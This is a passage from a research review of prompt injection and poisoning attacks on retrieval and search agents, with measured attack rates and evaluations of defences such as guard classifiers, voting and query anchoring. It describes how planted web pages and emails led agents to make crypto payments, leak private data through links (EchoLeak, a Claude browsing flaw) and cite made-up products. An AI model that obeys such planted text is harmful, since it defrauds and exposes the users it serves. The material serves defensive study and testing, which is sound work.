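In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task, which makes similar behaviour more likely. An attacker trained this way receives a reward when its text controls the target agent. Wang and colleagues describe three examples: RL-Hammer, PISmith and GPT-Red. The first two reached success rates of 96% to 100% on InjecAgent against three small OpenAI models with ten attempts, while older programs that start a new search for each case reached between 1% and 65%. Training typically takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and the resulting attacker often works poorly on other models. GPT-Red's developers addressed this by training against many agents, but this took about as much computing power as fine-tuning a frontier model. PIMiner also reached 100% on the same three InjecAgent targets without reinforcement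 learning, though on only 30 cases.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish some of their own red-teaming results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

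These results are strong, but they don't justify calling the problem "solved". If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The 2.0% already covers 15 attempts, unlike the 2% in the earlier calculation. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 13%.

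One overall score can hide differences between settings. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Yet Simula, a Norwegian research institute, lists weaker protection against prompt injection among the model's regressions in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's summary shows that Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model but worse than another on coding and computer-use safety tests.

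Other companies have published less detail, at least for older models. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but no breakdown by type of agent or number of attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving success rates.

None of these results measures retrieval. In one earlier card, Anthropic divided its tests with adaptive attackers into coding, computer use and browser use. The browser tests come closest to a search agent because the model reads web pages, but they don't show whether a planted page would rank highly, pass a grader or change the next query. A low injection rate is also little evidence that a model resists false claims, which were the more effective attack in SIREN. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

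### A protocol for testing one pipeline

A developer has to test a particular retrieval agent to know how well it resists prompt injection. The following procedure combines the useful features of the experiments above.

1. Choose questions that users are likely to ask, and give the attacker a goal for each that a scorer can check. Include both false claims and instructions.
2. Run each question several times without an attack, and save the queries and answers. These runs show how much the agent varies by itself.
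3. Add the planted passage to the corpus, rebuild the index and run the whole pipeline. Repeat this with a harmless passage of similar length on the same topic, to separate the effect of the attack from that of an extra document.
4. Record the four outcomes in the table below for every search round.
5. Let the attacker revise the passage. Report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with what the attacker could see.
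6. Run each successful passage again in new sessions and with reworded questions.

| Outcome | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever returned the passage | Its rank in each round | The number of passages the system fetches |
| The grader or reranker kept it | The verdict or new rank, and whether the text reached the generator | How the system treats the harmless passage |
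| It changed the next query | The exact query, and any names or claims found only in the planted passage | Queries from the runs without an attack |
| It changed the answer | Whether the answer meets the attacker's goal, and whether it is still correct | Answers from the runs without an attack |

If the agent has no separate grader, the developer can record which pages it opens, summarises or cites. When an attack fails at retrieval, the developer can run a frozen-context test of the same passage to see whether the later steps would have stopped it.

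Recording all four outcomes is important even after a rejection. Suppose that in 200 runs, the retriever returns the planted passage 120 times, and the grader keeps it 90 times and rejects it 30 times. The agent gives the attacker's answer in 18 runs, for an end-to-end rate of 9%. If the grader kept the passage in 12 of those runs and rejected it in the other 6, the attack worked in 13% of the runs where the grader kept the passage and 20% of the runs where it rejected it. The developer could then check the saved queries to see whether the rejected passage had sent the agent to another of the attacker's pages. If so, a stricter grader could make the problem worse, and the developer should first stop the query writer from reading rejected text.

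## Evidence from deployed systems and the open web

The attacks that testers write for red-teaming may be quite different from the text that real attackers publish, much of which may never reach an agent. Evidence about real attacks comes from scans of web pages, studies of what research agents retrieve, and reports of flaws in commercial products.

### Instructions already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

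That is about 8 pages per million, so an agent that read 100 random pages would have about a 0.08% chance of opening at least one of them. Agents don't choose pages at random, though, and rates were higher on some kinds of site, such as job boards and shops, and lower on the 10,000 most popular domains.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, but the searches targeted known phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The injections are also less varied than the number of hosts suggests, because a single template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string endlessly, accounts for 1,018 of the hosts.

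The table shows what the injections were for. One injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
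| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and only 2% appeared in users' comments. Many operators seem to have wanted to keep AI companies from copying their content. Their text still counts as prompt injection, but it usually isn't an attempt to deceive the model's user. The promotional injections are the most relevant to search agents. They include 542 that tell a model to cite a particular source, though these come from just two hosts.

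About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends alongside a page, so a RAG pipeline that indexes only the page's text would not store them. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, they found that only 236 of these injections were visible to people, while 2,703 were present but hidden, for example in text the same colour as the background. A program that extracts text from the page could still read the hidden ones.

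Some injections last a long time. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure excludes injections that appeared and vanished before October 2025. About a third of the injections in page elements had disappeared by January.

The scan gives a lower bound, because it could find only known phrases in text. It would miss a false claim that contained no instruction, the kind of attack that worked better in SearchGEO and SIREN. Such claims can go unnoticed for over a decade, as did hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that one editor wrote for the Chinese Wikipedia. The scan would also miss pages that show planted text only to AI agents, and disguised instructions like those described in *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

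### How often these instructions work

To see whether the injections had any effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the model received the page as plain text, 1.1% when it received the HTML code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when it received the server's full response. The smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. The researchers suggest that converting a page to plain text removes clues that someone hid the instruction. RAG systems often index plain text, so they would lose the same clues.

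The low rates for HTML and full responses are not evidence that models resisted the injections, because in 20% and 26% of those runs, respectively, the model failed to produce a usable summary, as many pages were too long for it. The plain-text rate may also be lower than the true rate for injections that reach a model, since the conversion to plain text would have removed any in headers or comments. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

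These tests used real injections but not real agents. The model received one page and one task, with no search, grading or query rewriting.

### Reports from security companies

Google scanned Common Crawl too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) gives the archive's size as 2 to 3 billion pages a month and reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, this increase doesn't show whether such injections are common. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, which Google described as overwhelming in number. Google left social media, where anyone can post, for a later study.

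In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google reported no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used published research at scale.

Forcepoint, which sells security software, published a more alarming account in the same week of April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections from ten live websites. Two were meant to obtain money, one of them through a $5,000 PayPal transfer. One was meant to obtain a secret key, one to make the AI delete files, and one to send it to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to stop the AI from answering or to change what it wrote.

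Forcepoint showed that the ten injections were on the sites, but not that any of them had worked on an AI system. Several could be site owners' notices or jokes. One is an instruction to AI systems not to discuss the page, on copyright grounds, and to write a poem about corn instead. Another is an instruction to credit the site's author and mention cows repeatedly. A third has a label that includes the words "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack.

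Sewani also suggests that shared wording across sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but saw no proof of coordination. Shared wording can also come from people copying a well-known phrase. One of Forcepoint's examples tells the AI to send users to the site's own address. Khodayari and colleagues found a very similarly worded instruction 1,262 times, all on a single host.

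Security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise threats. Forcepoint ends its report by telling customers that its product blocks the listed addresses, and it later called the ten injections "working attacks", a claim its original evidence doesn't support. This doesn't make the examples false, but Forcepoint searched for alarming cases and published ten of them without measuring how common they are.

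### Criminal use

A report from Zscaler, another security company, contains stronger evidence of criminal intent. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a website offered a fake Python library (a package of reusable code). The site's creators filled the page with hidden search terms to raise its ranking. Human visitors saw a request to pay for a "developer key", while hidden text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying a small fee in cryptocurrency. Like the planted documents in *PoisonedRAG*, the page had one part to get it retrieved and another to control the agent.

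Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox on an agent with browsing and payment tools. The agent made the payment with 4 of 26 models: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest attack success rate in SearchGEO. The attacker's real cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so there is no evidence that an agent outside the test paid. Zscaler suggested that the attacker may have kept the fee low, at $1 to $5, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid attention.

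Zscaler's second example was a fake cryptocurrency site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the site fooled two models, but only when the testers didn't also supply the real site for comparison. This fits the experiments in which correct evidence protected agents from false claims.

Criminals also appear to be preparing further attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint found sellers advertising injection tools on closed criminal forums. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives a price of about $150 a month. The adverts show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

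### What research agents retrieve

Attackers can choose pages that agents already use, so injections can matter even if only eight pages per million are affected. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how easy such pages are to find by giving 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which searched Google and used GPT-4o-mini. Sites with user-written content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and more than half of those were from Reddit.

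The best page for an attacker is one that comes up however a user words the question. The researchers call this recurrence. For an agent $A$, a page $u$ and a set of related questions $Q$, it is

$$\rho_A(u;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[u \in R_A(q)\big]$$

where $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question $q$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 if it isn't. Recurrence is therefore the share of the questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set, giving it a recurrence of 1. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions.

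The choice of questions probably increased this overlap. Each topic consisted of one to three original questions and reworded versions, and all 11 questions that led to the YouTube video were versions of one comparison between two vacuum cleaners. The researchers also chose topics for which they expected agents to use such sites.

### From a forum post to a research report

The attack, WARP, adds a short recommendation for a made-up product or business to one of these pages. Zhang and colleagues simulated it to avoid misleading real people. Their software intercepted Google's search results and, if the chosen page was among them, added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract shown with each result. Whether the page appeared therefore depended on a real search engine rather than a simulated one, as in *FORGE*. The table shows the results with one altered page per topic.

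| Agent | Altered page returned | Fake name in report, when page returned | Fake name in report, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The range in the middle column, 38% to 51%, is the share of reports that named the fake product or business in runs where Google returned the altered page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract instead describes the 38% to 51% range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this description.

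Two features of the test helped the attacker. The researchers chose each page by looking at what the same agent had retrieved for the same questions, which an outsider could only estimate from ordinary searches. They also added the text directly to the snippet, but on the real web, Google chooses which words of a page to show and might leave out a new comment.

A second test avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words of planted text at the end. With three altered pages per topic, the fake name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, and the end of the thread was probably the worst position for the attacker.

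More varied questions reduced the risk considerably. The researchers collected 460 questions about medical supplements, most of them not approved by US regulators, and tested Co-STORM with altered snippets again. The altered text reached the agent for 21.5% of these questions, down from 61% in the first test, and a made-up supplement appeared in 10% of reports, down from 31%. When the text did reach the agent, the supplement appeared 46% of the time, close to the 51% in the first test, so almost all of the drop came from the altered text being retrieved less often.

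None of the three agents has a yes-or-no grader. OmniThink has the closest equivalent, keeping only the three chunks of text most similar to each section of its report, and had the lowest rates in the table. Co-STORM cited the altered snippet every time it received one. All three agents write their own queries, but the researchers measured retrieval, citations and mentions, not whether the planted text changed later searches.

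Zhang and colleagues examined the citations of two live commercial systems and found that user-written sites made up 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. This suggests that Gemini is more exposed, but they did not attack any live commercial system, so their results don't show how either would respond to planted text. Luo and colleagues found the same gap across the 34 studies they reviewed, none of which had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product.

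Some evidence suggests that people are already trying this kind of attack. After a draft of the research came out, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements changed their moderation practices and reported that manipulators were already targeting the forum. Online marketers also claim that writing for AI systems increases their clients' profits, though they have an interest in saying so. Neither source shows how often such text changed an AI system's answer.

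### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Reports of flaws in real products can show a complete attack on a deployed system. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which retrieves a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed a fix in May.

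The attacker only had to send the victim an email, but for Copilot to retrieve it, the email had to match a question the victim was likely to ask. Aim Labs' method, which it called "RAG spraying", was to send either one long email that would split into many chunks or several emails on different topics. The bait documents in *KidnapRAG* served the same purpose, but they had to match an agent's follow-up search rather than a user's question.

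Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the planted instructions made it find sensitive information in its context and add that information to a web address on the attacker's server. A request to that address would send the information to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack also had to evade a Microsoft classifier meant to detect prompt injections and a filter that removed links. The flaw was "zero-click" because the victim didn't need to open the email or follow a link.

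Software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a dozen other products had flaws similar to EchoLeak. Each product combined private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. A RAG assistant that searches a mailbox has the first two by design.

Microsoft rated the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

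EchoLeak shows that planted text could get through a commercial retrieval system and leak private data. It is unclear whether Copilot graded the email for relevance or rewrote the user's question before searching, so the case does not show which step before the answer could have stopped the attack.

### A website that steered Claude

In a more recent case, an agent could leak private information through its choice of which page to read next. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to open web pages. A planted page told Claude that, because of the tool's limitations, it had to find a user's profile by going through a directory one letter at a time. Each link contained a letter, so the links Claude opened could spell out private information to the website's owner. The researchers obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way.

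The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A person checking the page would have seen nothing unusual, and a scan like the one by Khodayari and colleagues would have missed them.

Anthropic told the researchers that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay them a reward. It fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. There are no known victims, and it isn't clear how often an ordinary search would have led Claude to such a page.

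A browsing agent's choice of the next link has the same role as rewriting a search query, although this attack didn't depend on query rewriting. In both cases, text the agent has already read influences its next request, which can carry private data. Whether Claude first checked the page's relevance is unknown. That check might not have helped, since a relevant page can still contain such instructions.

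### Why known cases may not reflect the real risk

Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so a run of successful demonstrations doesn't show how easily a typical attacker would succeed. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, but teams that tried and failed would have had much less to publish. Companies also usually fix a flaw before researchers describe it in public, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, so a published attack may no longer work.

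Other biases make real attacks look rarer than they are. A company may be able to search its records for an attack it already knows about, but a customer whose assistant leaked a file would often see only a normal answer. A fraudulent payment of a few dollars might look like any other software fee. An attacker who succeeds has no reason to report the attack.

False answers are especially hard to trace. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. No attacker was involved, and people noticed because the advice was absurd. If an agent recommended a slightly worse antivirus program because of a planted forum comment, the user would probably never find out.

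## Tests of defences

Users rarely notice a planted answer, so developers have to stop planted text before it takes effect. They can filter passages, mark them as untrusted, keep the search on the original question, or limit what any one passage can change. Each of these defences reduces the number of correct answers, slows the system or requires extra model calls.

### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier reads each passage after retrieval and blocks those that look like injections. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tested three existing guards on its seven shopping-assistant attacks. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest guard, Prompt Guard 2, on attacked and clean product listings from 104 queries.

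They scored the guards by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of attacks the guard catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows F1 on equal numbers of attacked and clean listings.

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override instruction | 21% | 2% | 96% | 99% |
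| CORE-review | 11% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| CORE-reason | 11% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| TAP | 20% | 42% | 0% | 95% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 21–74% | 1–2% | 1–81% | 90–99% |

The existing guards missed nearly all cases of CORE-review and CORE-reason, the two attacks that worked best end to end. Prompt Guard 2 caught almost every override instruction, but this added little protection because retrieval and reranking already stopped most of them.

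The fine-tuned guard averaged 96.9%, and the researchers conclude that current attacks are easy to detect. However, its training data included attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who knew about the guard could reword an attack to try to evade it.

### Why rare attacks lead to false alarms

When about one listing in ten contained an attack, the fine-tuned guard's average F1 fell to 81.2%. False alarms rose from about 3% to 29% of all alarms.

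Most of this rise is simple arithmetic. If a share $p$ of passages contain an attack, and the guard catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean passages, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pr}$$

The balanced test implies that $r$ was about 96.6% and $f$ about 2.8%. The table applies these rates to a million passages. The injection frequency in the last row is close to that of known injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

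| Passages with an attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 483,000 | 14,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 96,600 | 25,200 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 966 | 27,972 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 28,000 | 99.97% |

The researchers attribute the 29% to the rarity of attacks, but rarity alone would raise the figure only to about 21%. The guard must also have flagged a larger share of the clean listings in this test, roughly 4.4%.

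The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Suppose an agent reads 30 clean passages over three rounds to answer a question, and the guard has an independent 2.8% chance of wrongly flagging each passage. The chance that it flags at least one is then 57%. If the system only drops the flagged passage, the others will often contain the same information, though a multi-step question may depend on the missing one. If an alarm ends the run, more than half of such questions will go unanswered.

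### A detector that also reads the question

Some sentences are suspicious only in certain contexts. An instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector with about 0.5 billion parameters that reads the user's question and the retrieved text together. One larger model wrote 5,233 examples, a second labelled them independently, and Rai trained the detector on those where the two agreed.

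On 659 test examples from the same source, the new detector caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless text. An existing classifier from the company Protect AI, which read only the retrieved text, caught 88.8% and wrongly flagged 7.0%. Rai also tested pairs in which the same sentence appeared once in a harmless context and once in a malicious one. The new detector classified both correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's classifier.

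The question helped mainly in ambiguous cases. When Rai left it blank, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless text.

The detector did far worse on false claims. It caught only 2 of 300 passages from *PoisonedRAG* (0.7%), compared with 14.3% for the same model before training. According to Rai, the detector had not learned to find these passages because they contain false facts and no instructions. Luo and colleagues cite a similar result from SCI-Defense, a study of manipulated product rankings, in which standard text filters caught none of the attacks that relied on meaning rather than odd wording.

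False-alarm rates also vary with the guard's version and the text it scans. An earlier version of Prompt Guard flagged 69% of Rai's harmless examples, whereas Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the clean product listings. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms on the documents the system will retrieve.

### Judging the source

A system can instead judge a passage by who published it. Luo and colleagues describe AuthRank, which gives sources an authority score, much as a search engine uses links to rank pages. This can catch a false claim that has no suspicious wording, as long as trusted sites are hard to alter. Attacks like WARP and SIREN get around it by editing a page that already has a good reputation.

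Excluding forums and other user-written sites would keep some of these edits from reaching the agent, but the agent would also lose first-hand accounts of products and treatments. Checking citations is not a substitute, because a report can accurately cite a poisoned page.

### Marking and filtering text in every round

*KidnapRAG* tested three defences on agents that search repeatedly, applying each one in every round. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks which text comes from outside. RAGDefender filters out passages that look planted, partly by comparing them with one another. The table shows how often the sequence of planted documents still produced the attacker's phrase on HotpotQA.

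| Agent and model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

The attack success rate fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and defence. It rose for Llama with Sandwich and for Qwen with RAGDefender, but each test used only 100 questions, so chance could explain both increases. No defence worked well for all four models.

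Sandwich and Spotlighting were more effective against direct commands. An older attack that combined several kinds of command succeeded against Qwen 30% of the time without a defence, 7% with Sandwich and 6% with Spotlighting. Most documents in the newer attack only suggest another search, which an agent may run even when it identifies the text as external.

Blocking the attacker's phrase didn't always restore the right answer. With Llama, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 64% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 20% to 11%. Without an attack, this agent answered 75% of questions correctly. QwQ with RAGDefender recovered much better, answering 67% correctly under attack and 71% without one.

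### Keeping the search on course

Root Query Anchoring, from Pan and colleagues, acts on the agent's next query instead of the retrieved passages. Each time the agent generates follow-up questions, the software puts the user's original question back into the prompt. This is meant to stop the agent from building a branch of research on something a planted document introduced.

On ten questions, anchoring cut the weighted share of a report's claims that match the planted documents (PRISM) from 38.5% to 18.3%. A separate score for the report's usefulness rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Anchoring may therefore improve research even without an attacker, by reducing digressions.

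Reminding the agent of the original question helps less against planted text that stays on topic. If a planted page about the Colorado orogeny named an invented region instead of the High Plains, a search for that region would seem just as relevant to the question as a search for the High Plains, and the reminder wouldn't help the agent tell which name is true.

Luo and colleagues found this weakness in their test of agenda seeding, in which planted pages introduce an invented measure of product quality. Anchoring failed to stop the attack because the agent was still comparing the products the user had asked about, and injection detection failed because the pages contained no instructions to detect.

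### Tracking suspicion across steps

An attack spread over several documents may look harmless at each step. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, added a separate model that keeps a running written summary of anything suspicious. At each check, it reads the previous summary $\Phi_{t-1}$ and the new material $o_t$, then writes an updated summary:

$$\Phi_t = f_\theta(\Phi_{t-1}, o_t)$$

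The defence checks the user's question, the agent's choice of tool, the retrieved passages, other tool outputs and the final answer. After each check, it lets the material through, rewrites it to remove the threat, or stops the run.

The researchers give a simple argument for having a detector remember earlier steps. If a detector has a 50% chance of catching an attack, three independent checks would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if the detector sees essentially the same text each time and makes the same decision, three checks are no better than one. Evidence remembered from earlier steps can change that decision.

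With GPT-4o, the full system cut the success rate of poisoned text from 76.5% to 15.7%. A second experiment on the same benchmark removed parts of the system:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5% |
| All five checks, no memory | 56.7% |
| Final answer only, with memory | 43.9% |
| All five checks, with memory | 30.3% |

The last row describes the same design as the full system, yet its rate is almost twice the 15.7% in the main results. Singh and colleagues don't explain the gap. Memory helped considerably in this experiment, but the size of the overall benefit is uncertain. The researchers also assumed, without measuring it, that one check without memory would match the 56.7% for five checks, so the experiment doesn't confirm that extra checks are useless without memory.

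The system was much weaker against attacks that led the agent to choose the wrong tool. These still succeeded 63.5% of the time, down from 82.1%. A harmful choice of tool can look reasonable even when the system remembers earlier steps. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed lists of permitted tools for this problem.

On ordinary questions, relevance scores barely changed, but the average response time rose from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds. The monitoring model also reads the planted text, so an attacker could try to influence its summary.

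### Keeping passages apart inside the generator

When a generator reads several passages together, a planted one can change how the model interprets the others. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, blocked this influence by changing attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens to interpret later ones. With this change, the model processes each passage without using the others, but can still draw on all of them when it reads the question and writes the answer.

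The table shows attack success rates for Llama-8B on HotpotQA. The pipeline ran a single search, and the researchers inserted the planted passages directly into the results.

| Planted passages | No defence | RAGDefender | Separated passages | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68% | 70% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 77% | 32% | 63% | 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 82% | 38% | 67% | 26% |

RAGDefender looks for similarities between passages, which probably explains why it did so badly against a single planted one. Separation alone worked best in that case, while using both defences worked best against several planted passages.

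When one passage in five was planted, separation also raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 23%. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy until the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model. Developers can use it only on models whose attention they can modify, which excludes models they access through a company's interface.

### A guarantee from majority voting

Robust aggregation limits how much a few planted passages can change the final answer. In the simplest version, the model answers the question several times, using a single passage each time, and the system takes a vote among the answers. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, uses a more elaborate version.

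Suppose that without an attack, the leading answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. An attacker then replaces $a$ of the passages. In the worst case, each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

$$n_1 - a > n_2 + a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

Suppose seven of ten passages support the correct answer, one supports a wrong answer and two don't help. In the worst case, each planted passage replaces one that supports the correct answer. Two planted passages would then leave the vote at 5 to 3, and a third could produce a 4–4 tie. If only three of five passages support the correct answer and one supports a wrong answer, a single planted passage could produce a tie. The guarantee is therefore weakest when there is little good evidence. It also preserves whatever answer the original passages would have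 produced, even if that answer is wrong.

Voting on complete answers would also fail on the High Plains question, because the answer combines two facts from different passages and the model would read each passage alone.

### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages before the model answers. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and converts each group into an embedding. It then looks for the tightest cluster that covers more than half of the groups and selects the group at its centre. The model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

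For this to work, more than half the groups must contain no planted passage. With $K$ passages, groups of $n$, and $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

The condition holds with one planted passage, which leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but fails with two, which leave only 20 clean. Tan and colleagues report poisoning 20% of the eight passages, or 1.6 on average, so some of their tests may not have met the condition.

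The table shows their results for *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions.

| Model and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

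PRA-RAG nearly eliminated the attacker's answers, but with Vicuna it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when there was no attack. Tan and colleagues say accuracy without an attack was largely unaffected, which fits the Mistral result better. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took 26 to 27.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the measured results. It limits how far the combined embedding can move, but the answer can still change within that limit. With Vicuna on these questions, the limit averaged 1.74 radians, or about 100 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees already have a cosine similarity of zero, so the planted text could change the meaning almost completely without violating the guarantee.

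### Why a guarantee for one search may not cover the next

A voting guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted passages in the results. In agentic RAG, an attacker may be able to exceed that limit by changing the agent's next query.

Suppose the first search for the orogeny question returns ten passages, of which three mention the High Plains and seven mention no region. The attacker replaces two of the three with pages that mention an invented region. If the agent chooses its next query by a vote, the invented region wins two to one. Searching for that region may return only the attacker's passages, and no voting rule can recover the right answer from them.

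Luo and colleagues point out that existing guarantees cover only one search. A guarantee for the whole run would have to protect every query as well as the final answer, and it would have to assume a limit on the number of planted passages in each round. The bait documents in *KidnapRAG* could break that assumption from the start by filling all of WebThinker's first results.

### Limits built into the agent

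A developer can also limit what planted text can do, even if it goes undetected. The table compares four such limits for a pipeline like LangChain's.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each passage separately and allow only "yes" or "no" | One passage changing the verdict on another | A false claim on the right topic passes | 30 grading calls instead of 3 for three rounds of ten passages |
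| Keep retrieved text from the rewriter and the query writer | Planted text wording the next query | Planted text reaches the generator | The agent can't follow leads from one page to another |
| Cap the number of rounds | Endless searching | An attack succeeds within the cap | Long questions go unanswered |
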